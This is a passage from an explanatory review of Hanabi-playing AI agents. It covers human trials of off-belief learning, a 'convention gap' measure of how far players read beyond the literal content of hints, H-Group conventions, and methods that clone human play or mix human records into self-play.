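After each set of four games, participants rated eight statements on a seven-point scale. Siu and colleagues combined the answers to six of these into a *teamwork rating* from 0 to 35. The six covered whether the pair had good teamwork, whether each player understood the other's intentions, whether the agent was trustworthy and predictable, and whether the team would do well in future. During play, participants could press a button to mark the agent's last move as "questionable". The researchers gave no examples of such moves, to avoid influencing what people objected to.

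### Better with people, worse with unfamiliar programs

The off-belief agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings in the study. They also scored more with people than Other-Play and Any-Play did. The games with Clone Bot had predicted this result, which is the best evidence so far that those games rank these methods in the right order.

Someone looking only at games between programs would have reached a different conclusion. The table gives the average scores from these games, and the last column shows how each agent scored with agents produced by other methods.

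| Agent | With its own copy | Cross-play | With unfamiliar agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.90 | 23.00 | 16.40 |
| Any-Play | 23.13 | 22.00 | 16.13 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 21.27 | 21.17 | 12.54 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.43 | 23.30 | 14.82 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.17 | 23.93 | 13.54 |
| SmartBot | 23.29 | – | 10.39 |
| HolmesBot | 20.68 | – | 6.20 |
| RandomBot | 1.18 | – | 1.64 |

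Other-Play and Any-Play did best with unfamiliar programs, but people scored lower with them than with the off-belief agents and rated them poorly. Excluding RandomBot, the last column does not correlate significantly with the teamwork rating (r = 0.05). So an agent that plays well with many different programs may still be a poor partner for people.

The choice of programs may be part of the explanation. The pool contained several close relatives of Other-Play, including versions of SAD, the self-play method Other-Play was built on. An average over that pool is probably too high for agents that play like SAD. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that a different pool could produce a stronger or weaker correlation.

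The study provides much less information about differences between the off-belief levels. Siu and colleagues present the ratings and the scores with people only in plots, and give no averages for any agent in the text or tables. There are therefore no exact figures for the off-belief agents' lead over Other-Play or for the differences between levels 1, 2 and 4. Siu and colleagues describe the three as one group of well-liked agents.

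Level 1, the purely grounded agent, scored about two and a half points less with Clone Bot than level 2 did, but the study gives no figures to show whether there is a similar gap with people. It does suggest that a partner who reads nothing into people's choices need not annoy them, at least compared with the other agents tested.

SmartBot's result is harder to interpret. Siu and colleagues describe its ratings as comparable to Other-Play's and consider this consistent with their earlier work, although people clearly preferred SmartBot in 2021. The mix of players may account for the change. In the 2021 experiment, mainly experienced players rated Other-Play below SmartBot, while novices rated the two similarly, and the 2025 study had a much larger share of novices. The 2025 study still answered the question left over from 2021 by showing that people can prefer an agent that learned without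 human records to one with hand-written rules.

### Scoring well and being liked

Across the seven agents other than RandomBot, people's scores with an agent correlated only weakly (0.20) with the teamwork ratings they gave it. Score therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. On the fitted line, a score ten points higher corresponds to a rating only about two points higher on the 35-point scale. Including RandomBot raises the correlation to 0.35, mainly because everyone could tell it was a hopeless partner.

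Siu and colleagues compare such correlations and argue that an agent's average score with other programs predicts how a person will rate it better than its score with actual people does, but the evidence is thin. Without RandomBot, cross-play scores correlate with ratings at 0.23, barely more than the 0.20 for scores with people. The cross-play figure also covers only the five agents trained by reinforcement learning, since the hand-written ones have no separate training runs to pair up. Self-play scores cover all seven agents and correlate with ratings at 0.17, slightly less than scores with people.

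Luck also complicates the comparison. A person's score over a few games depends partly on the deal, which weakens its correlation with anything else. The scores for programs playing with each other are averages over many games, so most of the luck cancels out.

The weaker claim, that people care about more than points, has better support. It fits the 2021 experiment, in which some people rejected the partner with whom they had scored twice as much, and the payment scheme makes it more convincing. The claim also means that a trial needs both measures. The off-belief agents did well on each, so the case for them does not depend on which matters more.

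### The moves people objected to

Discarding a card that hints have shown to be playable seems to be a particularly damaging mistake. Playing the card would have scored a point, and the partner who gave the hints can see that the agent has wasted them. The frustrated participant complained about this in 2021.

Agents that discarded known playable cards more often received lower ratings. Leaving out RandomBot, the seven agents' discard rates for these cards ranged from almost 0% to 0.5% of turns. The fitted line falls by about four and a half points out of 35 over that range, a slope of nine points per percentage point. The discard rates come from games between programs, and the agents may have behaved differently with people.

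HolmesBot and SmartBot, the two hand-written programs, had the two highest rates among the seven. The correlation may therefore reflect some other difference that people noticed between hand-written and trained agents.

The button for questionable moves offers more direct evidence. The agent should have known that the card was playable in 13% of the clicks after a discard, and that it was unplayable in 43% of the clicks after a play. Both mistakes are rare when programs play together, so people apparently noticed them and objected. But Siu and colleagues do not break the clicks down by agent, and some of the clicks after discards probably came from games with RandomBot, which discarded known playable cards on about 4% of its turns.

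These findings suggest why grounded play might appeal to people. In the games between programs, level 1 played known playable cards on 13.1% of its turns, more than any other agent in the trial, compared with 10.9% for Other-Play and 9.2% for SmartBot. The original experiments by Hu and colleagues showed the same tendency, since level 1 knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it played. If someone tells such an agent both the colour and the rank of a playable card, the agent is likely to play it. That may be enough to make the agent seem sensible, even though it misses whatever else the hint was meant to convey.

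### Which trait did people like?

We cannot tell from the study which traits made the off-belief agents popular, because the agents came from earlier research and differed in many ways at once. Siu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these traits in a single statistical model, but the traits were too closely correlated for the results to be stable. The researchers therefore tested each trait separately.

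Siu and colleagues measured how evenly each agent spread its choices over the possible actions, and found that more varied agents received higher ratings (r = 0.30, excluding RandomBot). But the three off-belief agents were also the three most varied of the seven, so the correlation could have arisen because people liked variety or because they liked something else that off-belief agents have in common.

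The strongest association involved *instantaneous coordination*, which measures how much one player's move reveals about the partner's next move. Siu and colleagues expected people to dislike both extremes, so they fitted a curve that rises and then falls (r = 0.33 without RandomBot). HolmesBot and Any-Play had the highest values, and people did not much like either, perhaps because these agents relied on immediate responses that people did not know to give. The off-belief agents had lower values, which increased from level 1 to level 4. This explanation is attractive, but seven agents provide only seven values of the measure, and a curve with three adjustable parameters can fit seven values fairly easily.

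The same limitation affects all the measurements taken without people. The study has hundreds of ratings, but each agent has only one value each for variety, coordination and cross-play. More participants would give a better estimate of how much people like these agents. Finding out why they like them would require more agents, or agents that differ in only one respect.

### How far does the result reach?

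The comparison between agents is also weaker because HolmesBot, Other-Play and off-belief level 4 were added to the experiment late. The software could randomly assign people only to the agents available at the time, so comparing level 2 with Other-Play partly means comparing earlier volunteers with later ones. If the later volunteers were less skilled or harder to please, Other-Play would look worse than it should.

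The late addition of some agents probably does not explain the main result. People scored more with Level 4 than with Other-Play, and both were added late. They also scored more with Levels 1 and 2 than with Any-Play, and all three were there from the start. The groups were fairly small, though. The 241 participants produced 482 sets of games, an average of about 60 per agent, and Other-Play had the fewest.

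People also played with only one agent from each training method. This hardly matters for off-belief learning, because agents from separate training runs play together almost as well as copies of one agent do, so they must have similar habits. With Other-Play and Any-Play, pairing agents from separate runs of the same method lowers the score by about a point, so a different agent from either method might have suited people somewhat better or worse.

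A more serious concern is that experienced players may not agree. Only 93 of the 241 participants rated their prior familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or higher on the scale, and many rated it 1. Newcomers have few established conventions, so a partner who ignores conventions disrupts their play less. Someone who has played hundreds of games may find that level 1 is slow to act on hints, or that level 4 misinterprets them. Siu and colleagues recorded familiarity partly so that later work could analyse the ratings by experience, but they do not report such a breakdown. Experts and novices disagreed sharply about Other-Play in the 2021 experiment, which gives reason to expect a difference here too.

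No one in the study played with another person, so the ratings have no human baseline. The study also included no agent trained on human games. Siu and colleagues had considered Clone Bot and piKL3, an agent anchored to human play, but the developers had released neither, citing difficulties with the human data they had purchased. Siu and colleagues note that piKL3 had some of the best reported results with people. SmartBot was the nearest substitute, but it follows only a few human conventions that a programmer chose and wrote down, so its modest ratings are little evidence of what an agent could learn from thousands of recorded games.

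In the study, off-belief learning produced better partners than Other-Play or Any-Play, by both score and rating. None of these agents learned from human records, so the study leaves open whether an agent with access to such records would have done better still.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

The 2025 study appears to be the only published trial of off-belief agents with people. In September 2026, Fukushima and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on Hanabi with people and listed none that used off-belief agents, though their list is incomplete because it omits the 2025 study. Their own tests of off-belief learning used simulated games. Dizdarević and colleagues included the method in their 2025 challenge, but paired it with human proxies.

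*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* describes a trial with people, but their two artificial partners were a rule-based agent derived from human play and a reinforcement learning agent that had trained with it.

In the main trial of human-anchored play, Hu and colleagues paired people with piKL3, with a best response to a cloned policy and with human experts, but not with an off-belief agent. No published trial seems to have paired the same people with both kinds of agent.

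## How far do people depart from grounded play?

People find meaning in a hint beyond its literal content, and a grounded partner misses that meaning. In records of human games, experienced players regularly play cards they could not identify from the hints' literal content alone, and they are usually right.

### What players know about the cards they play

A simple measure is how much a player knows about a card when playing it. Dizdarević and colleagues calculated this for the two-player games behind their human proxies, which were played on Hanab Live, a website for Hanabi enthusiasts. They counted how many of each played card's two attributes, colour and rank, the player knew, then halved the average, so someone who always knew both would score 1. People scored 0.44 in these games and 0.42 in three-player games, so on average they knew less than one attribute per card.

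Hu and colleagues made a similar count for off-belief agents. Level 1 fully knew at least 60% of the cards it played. It knew only the rank of about another 28%, but those cards were safe whatever their colour, as a 1 is when the table is empty. Level 1 therefore scores at least 0.74 on the scale used for people (0.60 plus half of 0.28), though the two teams may not have counted knowledge in the same way. Higher levels play fewer fully known cards and move towards an even balance of colour and rank. Level 4 comes closest to Clone Bot, the network that imitates human players.

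Neither count measures how much risk a player took, because knowing one attribute of a card is sometimes enough to play it safely. A 2 of unknown colour is safe to play if all five stacks are at 1, but risky if only one is.

### Measuring the risk

Fukushima and colleagues measure the risk directly. For every card someone plays, they calculate the probability that it would fail under the grounded belief, which weights each possible hand by the number of ways the unseen cards could form it. If three red 1s are unseen, for example, there are 3 × 2 = 6 ways to put red 1s in two particular places. The literal failure probability is then

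p = (total weight of the hands in which the card fails) / (total weight of all possible hands).

The calculation has to cover the whole hand, because what a player knows about one card can limit what another could be. If hints show that one card is the last unseen red 1, no other card in the hand can be a red 1. Across all the games in the study, none of the 70,182 plays with a literal failure probability of 0 failed, and all 1,329 with a probability of 1 did.

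The *convention gap* is the average of p over many plays minus the share of those plays that failed. If the literal content predicts 30 failures in 100 plays and only 5 occur, the gap is 25 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games under three conditions: the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or rank meets the last condition. In about two million simulated plays with partners who met it, the gap was −0.01 points.

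### How large the gap is

The human pairs come from 425 games that 155 people played on Hanab Live in February 2026. Fukushima and colleagues first removed many bots, which follow programmed versions of the human conventions. Known bots had made plays in 457 of the 1,055 completed games.

Fukushima and colleagues took their games between people and programs from a 2017 experiment by Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, in which 228 people played with three hand-written agents. Outer gives its partner new information, preferably about playable cards. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action. Full does the same and also treats the person's hints as instructions to play or discard. Fukushima and colleagues then simulated games among seven rule-based agents, and games in which each off-belief level played with a copy of itself.

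| Who played the cards | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with another person | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People, with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| People, with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| People, with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
| Rule-based agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
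| Off-belief, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Off-belief, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

The human pairs made about 21 plays per game. At the predicted failure rate, between six and seven of those would have been mistakes, enough to lose all three lives twice.

A careful grounded player would not have made all of those plays. Fukushima and colleagues therefore looked at every turn on which someone in a human pair played a card, and checked what would have happened if they had played the card with the lowest literal risk instead. That card would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card the person chose. This is probably the fairest single estimate of what a grounded player misses, though it assumes that the player has to play a card. A grounded player could have waited for another hint, but that would have used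 a token.

The rule-based agents have almost no gap mainly because they play cautiously. More than four-fifths of their plays were certain to succeed, and such plays can't produce a gap. On plays with some literal risk, the gap was 45.2 points for human pairs and −3.5 points for the agents.

Level 1 has a small positive gap although it draws no inferences from its partner's choices. Its partner tends to hint at playable cards, so hinted cards succeed more often than the literal content of the hints predicts. From level 2 on, the agents play cards that are riskier, judged by literal content, than those level 1 plays, yet they fail less often. They learned this without any human games, so agents can depart far from literal content without human data.

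Level 5's gap is close to the human one, but level 5 may not share human conventions. Each level played with its own copy, and we can't tell from a gap which conventions produced it. Simple conventions can also produce a large gap. A simulated player that just played the card its partner had hinted at reached 15.5 points with a partner that hinted at playable cards.

The human figure is also probably higher than it would be for Hanabi players in general. Hanab Live's community publishes its conventions, so its players are likely to use more of them than casual players do.

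### The same people with different partners

People took about the same literal risk with all three agents in the 2017 experiment, but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. All 22 people who had played at least three games with both agents had a larger gap between literal risk and failure rate with Full, so individual skill does not explain the difference.

The likely reason is that people treated hints as suggestions to play, and Outer often didn't use them that way. The cards it hinted at were playable 43.5% of the time, compared with 57.4% for Full and 59.3% for Intentional. When people played a card on their next move after a hint, the play failed 30.8% of the time with Outer and about 8% of the time with either of the others. Yet Outer's hints were the most informative of the three in literal terms, ruling out slightly more possibilities across the person's whole hand.

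A 2019 study by Liang, Proft and colleagues, *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI Teams*, offers similar evidence. One of its agents used *implicature*, the meaning a listener infers from a speaker's choice to say one thing rather than another. The comparison agent relied on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Fukushima and colleagues report that the study collected 246 completed surveys, and that 41% of the people who played with the implicature agent thought their teammate was human, against 24% for the entropy agent. The result suggests that people notice whether a hint has a purpose, though an agent that seems human is not necessarily a good partner.

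Hints from people also carry information beyond their literal content. Full often played cards that people had hinted at, even when it didn't know the cards were safe. Based on the hints' literal content alone, 32.3% of all its plays were expected to fail, but 15.4% did. Outer and Intentional almost never took such risks, so they made no use of this information when choosing what to play. However, Full's readiness to act on human hints also led it to misplay about one card in six or seven.

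Fukushima and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on both partners, so tests between programs can't establish how an agent will communicate with people. They recommend measuring the gap in games with human partners and reporting it alongside the score. The gap can't replace the score, because a larger gap doesn't always come with a higher score. In games between people and programs, the overall gap was 16.4 points, far larger than for the rule-based agents, but the average strict score was 7.2, compared with 10.7 for the rule-based agents.

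### Which conventions could an agent work out for itself?

The H-Group is a community of Hanabi players that formed in 2016 and, according to its *About* page, agrees on its conventions before play. All the games that Dizdarević and colleagues collected follow these conventions, though players combine and adapt them. A few examples show how far a higher level of off-belief learning could get without human data.

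Suppose that on the first turn Alice points at one of Bob's cards and says "red". Under the convention in H-Group's *Card Notes*, this means the card is a red 1 and Bob should play it now.

A level 2 agent could work out the general idea, since it learns from level 1 that partners tend to point out useful cards, but it might still misread this particular hint. Every 1 is playable on the first turn, so a level 1 agent would do better to say "1", which tells even a partner that takes hints literally that the card is safe. If level 1 reliably does so, level 2 may sensibly infer from "red" that the card is probably *not* a 1, which is the opposite of the human reading.

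Hints that protect a card rely partly on convention and partly on grounded reasoning. H-Group players discard their oldest unhinted card, which they call the *chop*. If Alice hints "5" on Bob's chop, he keeps the card without needing a convention, because the deck has no second copy of it.

If she says "2" instead, he keeps that card as well. H-Group's *Save Clues* says the reason for protecting 2s is "not obvious", since each colour has two of them, but the group has agreed that they are worth protecting, and only by rank. If Alice said "yellow" to save a yellow 2, Bob would take the card for a yellow 1 and try to play it, according to H-Group's *Save Principle (Question 2)*. An agent might work out that 2s are valuable, but it would have to learn from people exactly which cards to protect and how.

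The *finesse* is harder to derive. H-Group's *The Finesse* gives a three-player example in which the next red card the team needs is a 3. Alice says "red" to Cathy and points at a red 4. Bob has no hinted cards and sees that the red 4 can't be played yet. He trusts that Alice has a reason for the hint, so he infers that someone holds the red 3. He can't see it among the others' hinted cards, so he concludes that it is his own leftmost card without a hint and plays it. Cathy sees this, realises that she has the red 4 and plays it next, so the team scores two points from one hint.

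An agent could perhaps infer from Alice's competence that the red 3 must be somewhere, but that would not tell it where to look. The leftmost card is the newest, so partners have had the least time to hint at it, but neither the rules nor the hint singles it out. An agent could learn to look there from the level below only if that level chose its hints according to where the partner's unhinted cards sit, which a grounded player has no reason to do. This fits Fukushima and Puphal's finding that even level 5 does not learn such signals.

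Some of H-Group's advanced conventions are codes. In one from its *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, Alice names the colour of a 5 that has had no hint before. If Bob would have to play two or more unknown cards to make the 5 playable, he plays his second unhinted card instead. Bob can learn this only by being told or by seeing others do it.

Blind plays like Bob's are rare in the two-player records, but they show the sharpest difference between human and artificial partners. In human pairs, cards that no hint had pointed to made up 5% of plays. Based on the literal content of the hints, 68.5% of these plays were expected to fail, but only 22.3% did. When people played such cards with one of the three agents, 72.2% were expected to fail and 84.3% did. The people playing with agents may have seen signals where there were none, or guessed without noticing that their partner had good reason not to hint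 at the card.

Level 1 made a similar mistake with a level 5 partner. The unhinted cards it played failed 19.5 percentage points more often than their literal content predicted. A partner's choice not to hint a card can be a warning, which a grounded player misses.

People go beyond the literal content of hints even without the H-Group's manual. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, recalls casual games at a summer maths camp where the players had little strategy but still took a hint to mean "play all", played from left to right, and sometimes played unhinted cards. MIT ESP's class handout *Hanabi II* (2023) labels basic hints to play a card or save a 5 as "universal", along with the less obvious rule about saving 2s. So an agent would need to know some agreed rules even to play with people outside the H-Group.

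People can't rely on every stranger to share their conventions. The website Board Game Arena lets the person who opens a table display the conventions for that game, and asks other players to respect them. An agent that plays with people without such an announcement has a harder task than many human players.

### Predictable discards and changing partners

In their conclusion, Hu and colleagues name two human habits that off-belief learning does not capture. The first is discarding predictably. An off-belief agent discards the card it calculates to be best, and a partner can predict that choice only by making nearly the same calculations. People sometimes accept a slightly worse discard so that everyone knows which card will go next.

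This predictability also gives hints more meaning. In an H-Group example, Bob's oldest card already has a hint, so the card next to it is the chop. Alice points at that card and says "blue". It could be a blue 2, which he can play, or a blue 4, which he must keep because the other copy is in the discard pile. Bob holds on to it until he knows more. He considers the blue 4 only because he and Alice both know that he was about to discard it. If Bob had no fixed discard order, Alice would not know which card needed saving.

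The second habit is adapting to a partner during a game. Someone whose partner has twice said "green" about an unplayable card may stop treating colour hints as invitations to play. Two people can also establish a new convention partway through. An off-belief agent interprets every hint as if the policy one level below had given it, no matter how often its partner has behaved differently.

Hu and colleagues did not measure how often people adapt, and the 2017 records show little sign of it. If people had learned to distrust Outer's hints, they should have played fewer cards that were risky given what the hints literally said. Instead, the cards they played with Outer looked slightly riskier than those they played with the other two agents. These averages are weak evidence, though, because the median participant played only two games, which leaves little time to learn a partner's habits, and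 two participants made more than half of all the plays.

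## What does starting from copied human play add?

Off-belief agents can learn most of what people infer from hints without seeing a human game. Fukushima and Puphal sorted plays by situation and compared how often each kind should have failed, judging by the literal content of the hints, with how often it did. On the conventions that people and agents share, people were not measurably closer to level 5 than to level 2. The clear difference was in hints about one card that convey something about another. About 4% of human plays came straight after a hint about a different card, compared with about 0.5% of level 5's. In 193 of the human cases, the hint named a colour and the player played a card that had received no hints. Judged by literal content, 69.6% of those plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did.

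Records of human games are the obvious place to learn such habits, and the simplest way to use them is to copy the players.

### Copying a player

For their 2022 human-anchored agent, Hu and colleagues obtained about 240,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena. They kept every game from a certain period, good or bad, and the average score was 15.88. Each game gave two training examples, one for each player, containing only what that player could see.

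The network reads the game so far and gives a probability to each possible move. Training lowers the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one player in one game is

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ).

Here aₜ is the move the person made on turn t, and hₜ is everything that person had seen by then. A move adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the network gave it a probability of 0.05. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often people choose each move.

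As with Clone Bot, Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours at random during training. The rules treat all five colours alike, so each record has 120 valid versions. In their off-belief work, shuffling helped more with three players, where data was scarcer. With 113,900 games, it raised the three-player clone's score from 13.07 to 17.46 points. But shuffling also erases any human habit tied to a particular colour.

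The 2022 clone's first choice matched the person's move 63.63% of the time in games it was not trained on. Many of the misses were probably sensible moves too, since a position often allows several. The two-player proxies that Dizdarević and colleagues developed from clones were similarly accurate, at 63%. The person's move was among their two most likely choices 82% of the time and among their four most likely 95% of the time.

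The 2022 clone scored 19.72 when playing with a copy of itself, almost four points above the average of the games it learned from. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the clone always choosing the most likely move instead of drawing one at random from its probabilities. Suppose that in some position 70% of players make the sound move and the other 30% make various mistakes. The clone would make the sound move every time. Like a majority vote, this removes blunders that few people share.

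A vote also removes skills that most players lack. If 40% of players would spot a clever signal and the rest would discard, the clone always discards. It becomes a steady player of middling strength, so an agent that trains with it gets little practice with experts.

### Where the copy breaks down

A clone outputs a move in every position, including those no person ever reached. One strange move leads to a position slightly unlike those in the records, where the next move is more likely to be strange too. The two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released last about 65 turns. If 1% of a clone's moves were ones no person would make, nearly half of the games between two clones would contain at least one such move (1 − 0.99⁶⁵ ≈ 0.48).

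Clones of human players tend either to play well or to score zero. The two built for two-player games scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves. They averaged about 19.5 and 19 points overall, or roughly 22 and 23 without the zeros. The two three-player clones, which learned from less than half as many games, scored zero in 76% and 66% of games but still averaged about 21.5 in the rest.

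Clones trained on very little data usually fail when they play with copies of themselves. Fukushima and Puphal cloned human play from 1,700 games, and two copies of the clone scored zero in every game they played together. Two copies of a level 5 clone trained on the same amount of data scored zero in 97% of games, so human play is not unusually hard to copy.

Fukushima and Puphal paired the human clone with level 5 to see which conventions the clone had kept. It had kept the most common one, playing its newest card straight after a colour hint about that card. On those plays, the gap between literal risk and failures was 59.9 percentage points, about the same as level 5's. The clone had lost the rare signals. On plays straight after a colour hint to a different card, the gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people playing with people. When the clone played its newest card without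 a hint about it, the play failed 95.5% of the time. They suggest that the clone had copied the act of playing an unhinted card without the circumstances that make people do it.

This comparison probably overstates the loss. The human figures come from games between people who use such signals, while the clone's partner almost never sends them. In the 2017 experiment, people who played unhinted cards with artificial partners also failed more often than expected from the literal content of the hints. A clone of level 5 avoided the problem with the same partner, but it had learned from that partner's games.

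Copies also improve with more data. Across situations, the correlation between the level 5 clone's gaps and the original's rose from 0.84 with 1,858 training games to 0.97 with 20,000. A clone of 240,000 human games may therefore keep some of the rare signals, though Fukushima and Puphal did not test one that large.

### Training a partner for the clone

BR-BC, the best response to a cloned policy, learns by playing with a frozen clone. A frozen partner is effectively part of the game, like the shuffle, so only the agent is learning. It learns by trial and error what the clone's hints usually mean and how the clone responds to the agent's hints.

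Even a very poor clone can be a useful training partner. Dizdarević and colleagues cloned human play from the small set of games they had released. The clone averaged 2.12 points with their human proxies, but a BR-BC agent trained from the same small set averaged 19.41. With a clone of their whole collection instead, the BR-BC agent reached 22.59. A BR-BC agent plays far more games than the records contain, so it learns to handle many positions that the clone would play badly.

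However, the agent can also exploit the clone's errors. Suppose the records contain almost no hints that repeat what a player already knows, and the clone happens to respond to one by playing its newest card. An agent that tries such a hint by chance will find that it works. It will then give one whenever the newest card is playable, and a person who receives it won't know what it means.

V(B, C) is the average score of agent B when it plays with the clone C, and V(B, H) is its average score with people. Training uses only V(B, C). It can raise this score by making B better at the game or by finding tricks that work with C but not with people. The policy with the highest V(B, C) among the many that the search could reach is likely to get part of its score from such tricks.

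The BR-BC agent that Hu and colleagues trained in 2022 averaged 23.19 with its clone. They thought this was suspiciously high for such a weak partner and took it as a sign of overfitting. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether the agent overfitted, because a best response should beat the clone's 19.72 even without overfitting.

Dizdarević and colleagues provide a more direct sign that such agents drift from human play. They used the same cross-entropy loss to measure how well each agent's probabilities predict people's moves. Guessing evenly among the 20 possible moves would give a loss of at most 3.0 per move. The clone trained on the small data set scored 0.86, and the BR-BC agent trained from that set scored 10.82. A loss that high means the agent often assigns almost no probability to the move a person makes. Some of the moves it prefers may be better, but others may be habits that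 people can't interpret.

Agents that practise with one unchanging partner can also fail badly in unfamiliar situations. Cui and colleagues saw this in k-level agents that had each trained with a partner whose own training was finished, and then played with partners from other training runs. In more than 90% of the lost games they checked, the agent had expected the play that lost the last life to gain points and every safe move to lose them, although a safe move would have kept all the points scored so far.

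### Putting the clone at the base of a hierarchy

A clone can also replace the random policy at the bottom of the two hierarchies. The three uses make different assumptions about the partner:

| Agent | Reads past moves as those of | Expects future moves from |
|---|---|---|
| BR-BC | the clone | the clone |
| K-level, level 2 | the BR-BC agent | the BR-BC agent |
| Off-belief, level 1 | the clone | a partner using the new policy |

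In a k-level chain with the clone as level 0, level 1 is BR-BC. This removes the main weakness of the usual chain, in which level 1 is trained for a partner that plays at random. But level 2 trains with the BR-BC agent instead of the clone. If BR-BC has learned to use pointless hints as a code, level 2 learns to follow that code. Each further level moves further from the human play that the clone copied. Training with a mixture of all the lower levels, as in a cognitive hierarchy, would keep the clone among the partners.

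Off-belief learning uses the clone only to interpret past moves. The clone's future mistakes don't enter the calculation, so the agent has no reason to develop tricks that depend on them.

Three of the four theorems in Hu and colleagues' off-belief work hold for any base policy, so they still apply when the base is copied from human play. The new policy is unique and almost never worse than the base. If further levels stop changing the policy, the result is close to an equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain more than a small amount by changing policy alone. The fourth theorem, that level 1 is purely grounded, no longer applies, because people choose hints by looking at their partner's cards.

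None of these theorems guarantees a good score with people. The second compares two copies of the new policy with two copies of the clone, so it doesn't establish how well the new policy would play with the clone, let alone with a person.

Even the first guarantee is less useful with a clone than with a random policy. Any laboratory can write the same random policy, but laboratories with different game records will have different clones and may produce incompatible agents. The clone must also give every legal move some probability. If it always chose its most likely move, almost any real game would contain a move it would never make, and the belief about the hidden cards would be undefined. But the records contain the least evidence about the small probabilities that unlikely moves need. If the clone gives an odd hint a 0.1% chance with one hand and a 0.01% chance with another, the agent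 treats the hint as ten-to-one evidence for the first hand, although both figures may be little more than noise.

### The pet game with a human habit

The pet game shows how a human base policy changes play. Alice can signal to Bob with a light or give up 5 points to show him the pet. Bob can then guess the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and get 0.5. Hu and colleagues solved the game with a random base policy, but the solution with a human base policy is easy to work out.

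Suppose that when people use the light, they turn it on for a cat 80% of the time and for a dog 20% of the time, and that they are equally likely to use it for either pet. Bob assumes Alice shares this habit. If the light is on, the pet is a cat with probability 0.8, so guessing "cat" earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points on average. That is more than 0.5, so Bob guesses. If the light is off, he guesses "dog" for the same reason. Alice expects Bob to follow this policy, so she can earn 10 by using the light and only 5 by showing the pet. She therefore always turns the light on for a cat and off for a dog, and two such agents score 10 every time, even though people who use the light follow this convention only 80% of the time.

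A much weaker habit would be enough. Guessing beats bailing out whenever 20p − 10 > 0.5, where p is the probability that the guess is right, so p only has to exceed 0.525. This makes the method sensitive to chance patterns in the records. Suppose people had no habit, but a laboratory estimated one from 100 recorded cases with the light on. Luck alone would push the share of cats far enough from a half to start a code about six times in ten. Another laboratory with other records could easily arrive at the opposite code, which is the same kind of problem that self-play has.

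Now let Alice be such an agent and Bob a real person who reads the light correctly with probability q. Signalling is worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

Showing the pet is worth 5, assuming that anyone who sees the pet guesses right. Signalling is better only if q is above 0.75. At q = 0.8 it earns 6, and at q = 0.7 it earns 4. Some people may also bail out because they don't trust the light. At q = 0.8, signalling is worse than showing the pet if more than about 18% of people bail out.

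The off-belief agent ignores q. It acts as if Bob will follow its own policy, so it uses the light even if few people would understand. If the clone reproduces how people respond to the light, a BR-BC agent does better because it learns q during training and shows the pet when q is too low. A purely grounded Alice always shows the pet and earns 5, whatever people's habits are.

With the roles reversed, the human base has a clear advantage. If a person with the 80% habit uses the light, a Bob that knows the habit averages 6 points, while a grounded Bob bails out for 0.5. To read people's signals, an agent needs only a good record of what people do, but to send signals it also needs people to respond as it expects. The Hanabi games between level 4 and Clone Bot suggest that much of the trouble comes from sending, since Clone Bot usually made the fatal mistake.

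### An experiment still to run

No published experiment seems to have started off-belief learning from a cloned human policy, or to have extended a k-level chain from one beyond BR-BC. Both methods have started from a random policy, which Cui and colleagues chose because it assumes the least about the partner.

The experiment would help explain why the off-belief hierarchy never learns to hint at one card and mean another. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a hierarchy whose beliefs rest on a fixed base policy may be unable to express such hints. But by their own account, the base policy gives a hint its meaning, so a base that already used these hints should pass their meaning on. However, a clone of human play loses rare signals first, so a human base might add least where the hierarchy most needs help, unless the clone is very good.

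### Mixing human records into self-play

Another approach avoids the frozen clone altogether. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained agents together in the ordinary way but also rewarded each one for agreeing with a few recorded moves. Each agent maximises

(average reward in self-play) + w · Σ log π(a | s).

The sum runs over recorded pairs of a situation s and the move a that someone made there, and w sets how much the records count. There only need to be enough records to steer self-play towards one of several equally good conventions, not enough to learn the game from. The partner is also learning, so it has no fixed errors for an agent to exploit.

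Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a version of this for a simplified learning process in which two players take turns switching to their best response. They assume that the more closely one player follows a convention, the more the other gains by following it too. Under this assumption, starting the players off with recorded moves from a convention never makes them less likely to end up following it, and some records make it more likely.

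Records of human play should guide the start of learning and then lose influence. Suppose five players each choose A or B and score a point for every other player who made the same choice. Normally they all settle on A or all on B. If a record forces one player to choose A forever, the other four can settle on B, leaving a split that would not otherwise last. In the researchers' experiments, however, keeping the weight on the records constant caused no obvious trouble.

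They tested the method on three tasks:

- **Traffic.** Ten agents drove around a grid, and in separate runs they learned to keep either left or right. Twenty recorded moves, two per agent, were enough to teach a newcomer the local side, though far too few to teach it to drive by copying alone.
- **Language.** A speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, which allows 6,840 different codes. Copying alone produced a good speaker, who needs only three symbols, but failed badly for the listener, who also has to find the way. The combined method worked for both.
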